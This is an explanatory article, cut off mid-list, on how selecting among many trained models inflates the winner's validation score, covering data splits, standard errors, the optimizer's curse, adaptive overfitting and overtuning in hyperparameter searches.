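# Choosing among many trained models: one validation score or several scores together

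## What the scores on each split measure

In machine learning, model selection means comparing several trained models and keeping one. Researchers usually score each model on examples that weren't used to train it, then keep the model with the highest score. When they compare many models, the top score partly reflects luck as well as quality. Some researchers therefore propose considering several scores for each model together. How useful this is depends on what each score measures.

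A small lending problem illustrates the whole procedure. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) holds 1,000 real loans from 1973 to 1975. Borrowers kept to the contract on 700 of them and broke it on 300. The task is to use 20 facts about each loan, such as its length, its purpose and the borrower's age, to predict whether it will go bad. Approving every applicant would be right on 70% of these loans, so a useful model has to beat 70%. The sample also includes far more bad loans than a bank would normally have. A model's true performance is the average score it would get on unlimited new data of the same kind, which here means data with the same artificially high share of bad loans.

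### Four sets and their uses

A candidate is one trained model, or one setting for training a model, among those under comparison, and the candidates together form the candidate pool. For the loans, the candidates might be small neural networks. Each network has weights, which training adjusts, and hyperparameters, which the researcher fixes before training starts, such as the number of neurons or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). The researcher needs data other than the training data to choose the hyperparameters. *Model selection*, a set of lecture notes from Georgia Tech, gives a simple example. If we choose a polynomial's degree by its fit to the training data, we will always choose the highest degree available, because that polynomial passes closest to the training points.

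Farias, Ludermir and Bastos-Filho (2022), in *Have we been Naive to Select Machine Learning Models?*, argue for reading several scores together. One of their datasets is an older coding of these same loans. They split each dataset into ten equal parts, with seven for training and one each for validation, holdout and testing. They kept the mix of classes about the same in every part, so about 70% of the loans in each part are good and 30% are bad.

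| Set | Loans | Purpose | What a model's score on it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 700 | Adjusting the weights | Fit to examples the model has already learned from |
| Validation | 100 | Decisions during the search, such as when to stop training | Performance on new loans, pushed up somewhat by those decisions |
| Holdout | 100 | The final choice among finished candidates | Performance on new loans, until the researcher picks a winner by it |
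| Test | 100 | One measurement, after the choice | Performance of the chosen model on new loans |

The training score is the least useful of the four for predicting performance on new loans. Farias and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which large enough networks fitted random labels without error and then did terribly on validation data. A model can therefore score 99% on its training data without having learned anything useful.

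The validation set has a less obvious influence on the model through early stopping. A network learns in epochs, which are passes over the training data, and after enough of them it starts to fit the quirks of those particular examples. With early stopping, the researcher computes the validation error during training and stops once it no longer improves. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, compared 14 rules for deciding when to stop, because most researchers at the time picked one ad hoc. Farias and colleagues set a patience of ten epochs, which in common usage means that training ends after ten epochs without improvement. The 100 validation loans never change a weight directly, but they determine which version of the network is kept, and that version tends to be one that happens to do well on them, even when the pool holds a single candidate. Farias and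 colleagues kept the holdout loans out of both fitting and stopping, so the holdout score is a fair measurement of any one finished network.

According to the Georgia Tech notes, a test set becomes a validation set once its score affects which model someone picks. The notes describe the training set as totally contaminated, the validation set as slightly contaminated and the test set as uncontaminated if the researcher is disciplined. Suppose a loan analyst gets a disappointing 71% on the test set and goes back to try a wider network. The analyst now has a second validation set and no test set, even though no test loan has entered the training data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, apply the same rule to every step that learns from data, including the choice of input features. In one of their teaching examples, the labels are random and the features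 are pure noise, so no valid method can do better than chance. Picking the features on all 60 cases before splitting them gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while picking them afresh inside each training portion gives 51.7%.

The names of these sets vary between works. *Learning Phases*, a chapter of the online textbook All Models Are Wrong, notes that books do not use "training", "testing" and "validation" consistently. "Holdout" is used even less consistently. In *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, Raschka (2018) uses "holdout method" for a simple split into training and test data. In *Train on Validation*, Tennenholtz, Zahavy and Mannor (2018) write "validation (holdout) set" for the data used to choose between models, as do the Georgia Tech notes. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), a study that forecasts births from survey and population-register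 data, uses the holdout set for the final measurement. From here on, the terms follow the table above. Validation data are used for the search, holdout data only for the final choice, and test data only to measure the result of that choice.

### How far one score can be off

A score on 100 loans is a measurement, and it has an error like any other. A model gets each loan right or wrong, so a model with true accuracy p behaves over n loans like n tosses of a coin that comes up "right" with probability p. The number of right answers has variance np(1−p). Dividing the count by n to get a proportion divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1−p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy:

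SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

Since nobody knows p, the measured accuracy stands in for it. Raschka's own illustration is a model that is right half the time on 40 examples: 20 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 3.16, or about 8 percentage points of accuracy. For a loan model whose true accuracy is 75%, the formula gives these values:

| Examples in the set | Standard error | Range that holds 95% of scores |
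|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 66.5% to 83.5% |
| 500 | 1.9 points | 71.2% to 78.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 73.8% to 76.2% |

On 100 loans, a model that is five points better than approving everybody can easily score below 70%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. If the lender mainly cares about the bad loans, the estimate is even less precise, because only about 30 of every 100 loans are bad. For a model that catches half of them, the standard error of that share is about 9 points.

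Comparing two models is easier than measuring the performance of one, a result that Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, credit to earlier statisticians. Part of the reason is that both models are scored on the same loans, and a loan that both get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the difference between their scores. If two equally good networks give different answers on ten of 100 loans, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points (√10 divided by 100). If each network were scored on a separate set of 100 loans, the standard error would be 6.1 points.

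The formula assumes that the n examples are independent. Baygin and colleagues give a medical example with 600 short brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 people, and a correlation of 0.6 between recordings of the same person. For predictions about new people, those 600 recordings carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Loans would raise the same problem if many of them belonged to a few borrowers. The formula also assumes that nobody picked the model for its score on these examples, and model selection breaks that assumption because it picks the model by that score.

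With enough data, the choice of split matters little. *Births are difficult to predict* retrained its best survey-based model on 25 other random splits to check that the original split was not a lucky one, and the original result fell near the middle. It skipped this check for its best register-based model because the final set held more than a million cases. At that size, the standard error of a 75% accuracy would be about 0.04 percentage points.

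A dataset of 1,000 loans is too small to spare many for measurement, since every loan in a measuring set is missing from training. According to the Georgia Tech notes, a small validation set gives a bad estimate of a model's performance, while a very large one gives a reliable estimate of a terrible model, because hardly any data remained to train it. A common remedy is to retrain the chosen model on the training and validation data together. This probably improves the model, but Baygin and colleagues point out that the retrained version is unmeasured unless another untouched set is still available.

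### Cross-validation

Cross-validation is the standard way to make fuller use of a small dataset. The researcher sets aside the 100 test loans, divides the other 900 into, say, ten folds of 90, trains a network on nine folds and scores it on the tenth. After ten rounds, each leaving out a different fold, each of the 900 loans has one prediction from a network that did not train on it. The cross-validation score is the average of the ten scores. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2010) describes repeating this for every candidate and keeping the one with the smallest estimated error.

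Here the researcher is choosing among settings, such as "40 neurons, this learning rate", and not among trained networks. Each score comes from ten different networks, none of which has to be used, because the researcher normally trains a new one on all 900 loans at the end. Farias and colleagues trained every network design eight times, each time with a different part of the data for validation, and then ranked the networks either individually or by the average over each group of eight.

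According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), the cross-validation score estimates the average error of the training method over random training sets, here sets of 810 loans, and not necessarily the error of the model in hand. Because models usually improve with more data, the score also tends to slightly overestimate the error of a network trained on all 900 loans. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise and fixed inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the particular fitted model. The estimate can show that a method is good on this kind of data, but not whether this training run was lucky.

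They also found that the usual error bars are too narrow. Each example is used for training in some rounds and for scoring in another, so the errors in different folds are correlated, and the textbook formula doesn't account for this. In one simulation, with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10% target. For the loans, the formula with n = 900 gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which could well be too small.

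### Which candidate to pick, and how well it will do

A researcher with a pool of candidate models has to pick one and estimate how well it will perform. *cross validation*, lecture notes from the University of Massachusetts, calls these tasks model selection and model assessment. Selection only requires the best candidate to score highest, but assessment requires the score itself to be accurate. Raschka gives an example of three models with estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If a flaw in the procedure lowers every estimate by ten points, the order stays the same and the choice is as good as before, but reporting 65% for the winner would be badly wrong. Conversely, even if each score is right on average, chance errors of a few points can still rank the wrong candidate first.

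The Massachusetts notes recommend separate training, validation and test sets when data are plentiful, with the test set kept in a "vault" until the end. *4Cast Lab* (2026), an open-source program for machine learning and statistics, builds in this separation. It picks the model with the best mean cross-validation score, then compares it with a benchmark once on the test set. Because the test rows played no part in choosing the model, this comparison is a valid test of one hypothesis fixed in advance.

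When there are too few loans to set any aside, a researcher can use nested cross-validation to answer both questions with the same data. The researcher leaves out one outer fold, runs the entire selection by cross-validation on the remaining data, retrains the winner on all of that data and scores it once on the outer fold. This is repeated for every outer fold. Ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidates require 10 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 1,010 training runs. Different outer folds may produce different winners, so the result estimates how well the whole selection procedure performs. Baygin and colleagues consider the extra computation unnecessary when the researcher fixed every setting before seeing the data.

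Arlot and Celisse use "oracle" to mean the candidate that is best on the unknown data distribution. Nobody can identify it in practice. In experiments, researchers approximate it by choosing the candidate with the best test score, which is called oracle selection, and they treat the result only as an upper reference.

Real selection rules have to rely on scores other than the test score. Single-criterion selection keeps the candidate with the best score on one split. Multi-criterion selection weighs several quantities at once, such as the scores on several splits, or a score and the size of the network. Farias and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented models. Model A scores 0.99 on training, 0.94 on validation, 0.92 on holdout and 0.85 on test. Model B scores 0.86 on training and 0.85 on the other three. A has the higher holdout score and the higher sum of training, validation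 and holdout scores. A rule must therefore penalize differences between a model's scores to prefer B, which Farias and colleagues consider more robust. The two models do equally well on the test set, so either choice will do, but the holdout score overstates A's test score by seven points and matches B's.

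## Why the best of many scores is too high, and when it picks the wrong model

Each validation score is a candidate's true performance plus a chance error. For one model scored once, that error averages zero, but in a large pool a lucky error helps put the winner on top. Selection bias is the resulting amount by which the winner's score overstates its true performance. Almost any selection produces some bias, but whether the researcher also picks the wrong model depends on how the candidates differ.

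### Equally good candidates

Suppose N candidates all have a true accuracy of 85%, and a researcher scores them on 500 validation examples. Each score has a standard error s of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 1.6 percentage points. The scores differ only because of noise, so the winner is the candidate whose score was raised most by noise.

If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the average size of the largest one takes a short calculation. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal error falls below z. The largest of N errors falls below z only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(z)^N. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest error, and averaging z over that density gives its mean:

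m_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ is the normal curve itself. Arbuzov (2026) solves the integral numerically in *Decision System Engineering*, a general model of how noisy judgments combine, and gets 1.539 for ten errors. The winner's expected excess is then s × m_N.

| Independent candidates | m_N | Expected excess | Expected top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 points | 87.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 points | 89.0% |
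| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.2 points | 90.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 6.2 points | 91.2% |

The last row is slightly too high because it uses the normal curve, and a score near 85% has less room above it than below. The exact binomial distribution gives about 5.8 points.

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of validation examples. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds about two points, while cutting the validation set from 500 examples to 125 doubles every figure in the excess column. Abu-Mostafa's lecture slides for a Caltech machine-learning course give a bound that depends on these numbers in the same way. For M models and K validation examples, the excess is at most of the order of √(ln M / K). People often use √(2 ln N) to approximate m_N, but it is inaccurate for small pools. For four candidates, it gives 1.67 instead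 of 1.03.

A better shortcut comes from finance, where analysts test hundreds of trading strategies on the same price history. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) uses a formula by Bailey and López de Prado:

m_N ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)), with γ ≈ 0.577

For 1,000 candidates the formula gives 3.26, close to the exact 3.24. The study ran 545 trials and had 139 days of test data, so by this formula the best of 545 worthless strategies would show a daily Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of about 0.26. None of the study's own strategies came near that.

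In *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation*, Rao, Fung and Rosales used cross-validation to compare increasing numbers of models on 100 examples with coin-flip labels, so every model had a true accuracy of exactly 50%. The best of 10 models scored 61.9% on average and the best of 1,000 scored 74.8%. In a single run with a million models, the best scored 85.6%. For the same numbers of models, the formula for independent errors gives 57.7%, 66.2% and 74.3%. The difference probably comes from cross-validation. Its errors on different examples are correlated, as Bates and colleagues found, so the scores vary more than they would with 100 independent coin tosses.

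The same reasoning can be used to test whether a gain is bigger than luck would produce. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) studied two programs that rewrite a language model's instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small validation set. One program made 20 comparisons on 50 maths problems and showed a gain of 6 points. To estimate the gain from luck alone, they took the score difference between the chosen version and the original on each problem, subtracted the average so that no true gain remained, flipped signs at random and kept the best of 20 simulated candidates. Over 20,000 repetitions, the median gain was 6.2 points. On test data, the program's gain was 0.4 points.

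The other program compared only three versions on 100 problems and also gained 6 points. Luck alone produced a gain above 4.9 points in only 5% of those simulations, and the gain on test data was 4.4 points. The check is still rough. In a later run with a different language model, a gain of almost 16 points on the selection set became a loss of 3 points on test data.

### Candidates that make the same mistakes

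Candidate models are rarely independent. They usually learn from the same training data and have similar designs, so they get the same validation examples wrong. If the validation set happens to contain many easy examples, all their scores go up together.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two candidates. Each error then splits into a part that all candidates share, with variance ρs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)s². The shared part moves every score by the same amount and can't affect which one is highest. Only the candidates' own parts compete, so the expected excess becomes

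√(1 − ρ) × s × m_N

We can estimate ρ from d, the fraction of examples on which exactly one of two candidates is right. If the candidates are equally accurate, the difference between their scores has variance d/n. This variance also equals 2(1 − ρ)s², and s² = p(1 − p)/n, so 1 − ρ = d / (2p(1 − p)).

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured agreement among 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. So d was about 15% instead of 38%, which puts ρ at around 0.6 and cuts the excess to about 63% of its independent value. With that similarity, the 1,000 candidates in the table would produce an excess of 3.3 points instead of 5.2. Mania and colleagues also found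 high similarity among models from a large random hyperparameter search, the more common situation in model selection.

### Candidates that really differ

Most pools contain better and worse candidates, and a high score is then evidence of quality as well as luck. Suppose true performance varies across the pool along a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation t, and the noise has standard deviation s as before. The best straight-line prediction of true performance from the score has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the score. The score is true performance plus an unrelated error, so the covariance is t² and the variance is t² + s². This gives

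E[true | score] = μ + t²/(t² + s²) × (score − μ)

When both curves are normal, the line gives the exact average true performance of candidates at each score. Arbuzov calls the fraction t²/(t² + s²) the reliability of the score. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates.

Suppose a candidate scores 90% on 500 examples, in a pool that averages 85%, and the noise in each score is s = 1.6 points. If the candidates' true accuracies vary as much as the noise (t = 1.6), half of the five-point lead is expected to be real, which puts the candidate's expected true accuracy at 87.5%. If their true accuracies barely vary (t = 0.5), only 9% of the lead is expected to be real, which puts it at 85.4%.

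For the winner of a pool of N, the score lies on average m_N × √(t² + s²) above the mean, and the part that isn't real is the excess. With 100 independent candidates and 500 examples, the figures are:

| Spread of true accuracy (t) | Top score | True accuracy of the top scorer | Excess | True accuracy of the best candidate in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 89.0% | 85.0% | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
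| 0.5 points | 89.2% | 85.4% | 3.8 points | 86.3% |
| 1.5 points | 90.5% | 87.6% | 2.9 points | 88.8% |
| 3 points | 93.5% | 91.6% | 1.9 points | 92.5% |

The top scorer is often not the best candidate. With a spread of 1.5 points, the researcher gets a model that is 1.2 points worse than the best one available. The top scorer is still the right pick, because the formula pulls every score toward the same mean by the same fraction. The order of the candidates therefore never changes, and the highest score always goes with the highest expected true performance. No rule that uses only these scores can do better on average. The 1.2-point gap comes from measuring with 500 examples. To reduce it, the researcher needs new information, such as more validation examples or a second quantity that provides information about true performance missing from the validation score.

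Decision analysts call this pattern the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper considers a manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. With three projects of equal true value and estimates that err by one unit, the chosen project's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 units on average, which is m_N for N = 3. This shortfall shrinks as the projects' true values move apart, though more slowly than the paper reported, because its simulation model contained an error (corrected in Smith and Winkler, 2007). When neighbouring projects differ by one unit, the expected shortfall is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the manager picks the best project 73% of the time. At two units, the shortfall is 0.21 and the manager picks the best project 92% of the time.

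A blog post with the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), explains that a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions are worth will be too optimistic, even though the decisions themselves are not bad. Smith and Winkler's paper and a related one that the post's author published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In model selection, that means estimating μ and t from the pool itself and then shrinking the scores with the formula above.

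Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the shrinkage formula on instructions that a language model had rewritten for itself, four at a time. They picked the best of each group on a small set of questions, then measured its lead over the group's average on several hundred others. When the small set had 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead measured on it remained on the larger set, depending on the model and the task. The formula predicted this share with an average error of 0.06 across nine settings. Its predictions were somewhat too high where a few rewrites had done extremely badly, because the normal curve doesn't allow for such failures.

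### When the top score is the wrong pick

The argument for picking the top scorer holds only if the scores are equally noisy, the models share a common mean, and the errors are either unrelated or equally related across the whole pool. Otherwise, a model with a lower score can be the better choice.

The simplest case of picking the wrong model comes from unequal noise in the scores. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies average 85% with a standard deviation of 2 points. One candidate scores 92% on 100 examples and another scores 89% on 1,000. The first score has a reliability of 0.24, so that candidate's expected true accuracy is 86.7%. The second score has a reliability of 0.76, which gives an expected true accuracy of 88.0%, so the second candidate is the better choice. A search creates this situation when it scores some candidates on less data than others.

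The noisiest measurements tend to win unless someone corrects for the noise. Arbuzov simulated ten bidders for an item worth the same to each of them, where some estimated its value much more precisely than others. The most precise bidder won 0.85% of the auctions and the least precise won 20.5%. In a real ranking, six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times as many as their share would suggest. A small school's average varies more from year to year.

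Picking the highest score can also fail when candidates come from model families with different average accuracies, because each score should shrink toward its own family's mean. With a reliability of one half, a candidate scoring 91% from a family that averages 80% has an expected true accuracy of 85.5%, while one scoring 90% from a family that averages 88% has an expected true accuracy of 89%.

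Trying more settings makes this worse. In *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, Guan (2018) considers a method with one tuning parameter that reaches a validation error of 10% and a method with five that reaches 6%. The second method may still be worse on new data, since it had far more chances to find a lucky setting. In the 500-example setup, if one method tries ten settings and another tries 1,000, all equally good and independent, the larger search's best validation score will be 2.7 points better on average, purely by chance. It would still be about 1.7 points better if each of that method's settings were truly one point worse.

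Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots based on people's votes between pairs of answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, a weaker family of models could rank above a stronger one by submitting several variants while the stronger family submitted one. Two copies of the same model, entered on the Arena for the study under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

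Errors that only some candidates share are harder to spot. Suppose candidates A, B and C come from a pool that averages 85%, where t and s are both 1.6 points. A is unrelated to the others, while B and C are similar enough to have exactly the same error, though their true accuracies differ. A scores 90%, B 90.5% and C 90%. B has the highest score, but its expected true accuracy is 87.0%, below A's 87.5%, because C's high score suggests that the error B and C share was a lucky one. If C had scored 85% instead, B's expected accuracy would rise to 88.7%, because the shared error would then look small. Hu and Tang derive the general formula, which discounts every lead but discounts a candidate's lead over similar candidates less than a lead that the whole group shares.

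### One strong model among many weak ones

A pool can also get worse as it grows. Suppose one candidate has a true accuracy of 90%, all the others have 80%, and the researcher has 100 validation examples. The chance that a particular weak model gets k or more examples right is the binomial tail

P(weak ≥ k) = Σ C(100, j) × 0.8^j × 0.2^(100−j), summed over j from k to 100

A score of 90 or more has probability 0.57%, so ten weak models rarely produce one. The probability of 94 or more is about 0.008%. Among 10,000 weak models, though, the chance that at least one gets there is 54%, while the strong model itself manages it only 12% of the time. To find out how often the strong model comes out on top, multiply the probability of each score it could get by the probability that every weak model scores lower, and add up the products. With independent errors the results are:

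| Weak candidates | Strong model alone on top | Strong model tied for the top | At least one weak model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| 100 | 53% | 11% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 11% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 7% | 85% |

If the researcher breaks ties at random, the chosen model's true accuracy averages between 88% and 89% with ten weak candidates but about 81% with 10,000, even though the winning score is higher.

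This is consistent with the earlier result. If only the scores distinguish the 10,001 candidates, the top scorer is still the most likely to be the strong model, but a candidate that scores 94 has only about a one in eleven chance of being it. The mistake was to add the weak candidates. If new candidates come from the same population as the old ones and their scores are equally noisy, a larger pool can only raise the expected true performance of the winner, however much it inflates the winner's score. A larger pool does harm when the added candidates are worse on average or have noisier scores. The harm also depends on validation set size. With 1,000 examples, the best of the 10,000 weak models would score about 85% on average, and the strong model would almost never score that low.

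Machine-learning researchers met the problem in the 1990s in programs that learn rules such as "if the loan is long and the borrower is young, expect a default". These programs search through possible rules and keep the ones that fit the data best. A greedy search follows only the most promising rule at each step, while a beam search keeps several alternatives open. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found that on many real datasets a more extensive search gave lower accuracy on new cases. They proposed starting with a greedy search and widening it step by step until a stopping criterion was met. The resulting rules were often more accurate than those from either a greedy search or a moderately wide beam search.

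In *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, Jensen and Cohen (2000) trace oversearching, overfitting and choosing the wrong input feature to the same mechanism. An algorithm scores many items and keeps the one with the highest score, without allowing for how many it compared. For example, a program that predicts loan defaults might try hundreds of cut-off points for the loan amount but only one split for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the borrower has a telephone. The best cut-off has had hundreds of chances to score well by luck, so the program will tend to prefer it even if the telephone question is the better predictor.

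Jensen and Cohen discuss several corrections, including Bonferroni adjustment, randomization tests and cross-validation. A Bonferroni adjustment requires stronger evidence in proportion to the number of comparisons. A randomization test shuffles the labels to estimate what the best score would be if there were nothing to find. Cross-validation helps when the original comparison used training data, but not when the researcher maximizes the cross-validation score, as Rao and colleagues did with their coin-flip labels. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) recounts that Ng showed in 1997 that picking the lowest validation error from a rich enough set of candidates overfits the validation data, and proposed passing over the top scorer.

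### Luck in a fixed pool and adaptation

All these calculations assume that the researcher fixed the list of candidates before seeing any scores, for example by writing down a grid of hyperparameter values. Often, though, the researcher uses the first scores to build the next candidates. Information about the particular validation examples then gets into the models, which is called adaptation, and the excess can grow much faster than with a fixed list.

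The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example in which a researcher generates many models that answer yes-or-no questions at random, scores them all on the validation set, and takes a majority vote of those that got more than half right. With 500 models and 500 examples, the best single model scores about 57% by luck. Around 240 models are kept for the vote, and on average each is about two points better than chance on these examples. Combining their small advantages gives the majority vote a score of about 72%, though its true accuracy is 50%, like that of every model in it. The vote adds only one candidate to the original 500, but the researcher built it using the validation scores.

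For k models fixed in advance and n examples, Mania and colleagues give a largest error on the order of √(log k / n). An adaptive strategy of the kind just described can raise it to √(k / n). Someone could score 257,397 models fixed in advance on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and with 95% probability every score would be within one point of the truth. Under the adaptive bound, the validation set would become unreliable after far fewer models.

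Splitting the data repeatedly doesn't remove the problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst used held-back data to check which single attributes were correlated with the label, used those checks to help build a classifier, and then scored it on the same held-back data. The classifier overfitted. It would also have overfitted with cross-validation or bootstrapping (resampling the data with replacement), because the same examples would still have been used both to build the final classifier and to judge it.

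Reusing a validation set seems to do much less harm in ordinary practice than in the worst case. Researchers built new test sets for ImageNet, following the original procedure, and re-scored published models on them. Accuracy dropped, but the newer models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, even though their designers had had years to adapt to the old set. Mania and colleagues think this is partly because the models are similar, since choosing among models that make mostly the same mistakes gives few chances to fit the quirks of a validation set.

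Adaptation is much more visible with small validation sets. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a set of questions that stayed the same each round. In the first round, before the questions had been used to choose anything, the measured gain of the accepted rewrites was 9.1 points too high with 16 questions, close to the 9.0 that the formula for a fixed pool predicted. By the end, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on these questions than on fresh ones when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

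The total rose more slowly than it would have if the fixed-pool formula applied separately to each round. With 16 questions, later rewrites overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while the formula gave 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest that this is because the current instructions owe part of their score to luck on those questions, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. This keeps out some harmful changes, but it may also keep out real improvements, and the experiments couldn't show how many.

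## How often a search on one validation score goes wrong

An inflated validation score does no harm if the search still picks a good model. To find out how often a search fails to do this, researchers compute every candidate's test score, hide it from the search, and then check whether the search rejected a better model. They have done this for small classifiers, thousands of published hyperparameter searches and, more recently, AI agents that build models on their own.

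### Tuning a small classifier for too long

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, gave an early demonstration with artificial data. They drew points from four overlapping clouds, two for each class, so they knew that no classifier could have an error rate below about 12.4%. Their classifier was kernel ridge regression, which labels a case according to its similarity to the training cases. It measures the similarity of two cases x and x′ as

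K(x, x′) = exp(−Σ ηᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

The sum runs over the features, and ηᵢ sets how much feature i counts. Two features and a penalty on complicated fits give three hyperparameters to tune. Cawley and Talbot trained this classifier on 4,096 points, chose the hyperparameters by true error, and got an error rate of 12.5%, so the classifier suits the problem well.

They then generated 1,000 datasets of only 64 points each. On each one, an optimizer adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error. Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. The average rise was small, but it was much larger on the single dataset they plotted separately.

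In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot kept one training set of 256 points and drew 100 random validation sets of 64 points and 100 of 256. With 64 validation points, the choice was usually good, but some sets led to models that were far too simple or far too complicated. With 256, the chosen settings were much closer to the best ones. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low random variation in a selection score is at least as important as being right on average, because an error that is the same in every score doesn't change the choice.

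They also tested thirteen real or standard benchmark datasets, including an older coding of the German loans. Here they compared the flexible kernel above with a simple one that uses the same η for every feature. For the loans, the flexible version has 21 hyperparameters and the simple one has two. They chose the settings by leave-one-out cross-validation, which leaves out one case at a time, and repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of most datasets (20 for the two largest). Four of the results show the pattern:

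| Dataset | Training cases | Features | Selection error of flexible kernel, relative to simple | Test error, simple kernel | Test error, flexible kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 700 | 20 | 3% lower | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Heart disease | 170 | 13 | 13% lower | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Waveform | 400 | 21 | 8% lower | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Image | 1,300 | 18 | 40% lower | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The simple kernel is a special case of the flexible one, so the flexible kernel's best settings can't be worse than the simple kernel's. The search failed to find them. On 11 of the 13 datasets the flexible kernel had the lower selection error, but on eight of those 11 it had the higher test error, so a researcher choosing between the two kernels by selection error would usually have picked the wrong one. The flexible kernel was significantly better on the test data only for the image dataset, which had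 the most training cases.

Tuning can also distort comparisons between methods. Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers that performed almost equally well when they tuned each one separately on every training set, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08 (lower is better). They then re-tuned one of them with a shortcut common in published studies at the time, using the median settings from the first five training sets for every training set. Its average rank improved to 1.23, the other two worsened to 2.38 each, and the difference became statistically significant. The shortcut had removed most of the harm from unlucky tuning, but someone using the classifier on a single dataset would not have that advantage.

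These benchmark results compare two searches, so they don't show how often a single search starts with a good model and ends with a worse one.

### Overtuning in published searches

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, set out to measure this. They call the candidate with the lowest validation error so far the incumbent. Let c*ₜ be the incumbent after t candidates and E(c) the true error of candidate c, which they estimate on a separate test set. Then

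overtuning after t candidates = E(c*ₜ) − min E(c*ₛ), taken over all s ≤ t

This is how much worse the current incumbent is than the best incumbent so far. It is zero if the search has never replaced an incumbent with a worse one, or has made up for every such mistake since. To compare searches on different problems, they divide it by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the first candidate:

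relative overtuning = overtuning / (E(c₁) − min E(c*ₛ))

A value of 0.1 means the search lost a tenth of its best gain. A value of 1 means it lost all of that gain, and a value above 1 means it ended on a model worse than the one it started with.

Suppose a lender tries five networks on the loans, with these invented error rates:

| Network | Validation error | Test error | Incumbent | Overtuning | Relative overtuning |
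|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 29% | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 26% | 26% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 27% | 4 | 1 point | 0.33 |
| 5 | 24% | 30% | 5 | 4 points | 1.33 |

After network 4, the search has lost one of the three points it had gained. Network 5 has the lowest validation error but a higher test error than the first network. Network 3 has the lowest test error, but it never counts towards overtuning because its validation error was never the lowest. Schneider and colleagues' separate measure, test regret, compares the final choice with every candidate tried. Here the final test regret is 30 − 24 = 6 points. The meta-overfitting, the gap between the chosen model's validation error and its test error, also happens to be 6 points.

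Validation error can be lower than test error without any overtuning. In one of Schneider and colleagues' examples, the first candidate has a validation error of 0.30 and a test error of 0.40, and the second has 0.20 and 0.35. Both validation errors are too low, but the search still picks the better model. A search that overtunes can also beat one that doesn't. They compare a search that tries one candidate and gets a test error of 0.35 with a search that tries ten and ends at 0.22 after passing up a model at 0.20. The second search overtuned by 0.02, but its final model is clearly better.

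They applied these measures to seven published collections of search results, which covered many learning algorithms and datasets. All the searches used random search, which draws settings at random, or a fixed grid of settings. Among the searches they analysed:

- about 60% showed no overtuning
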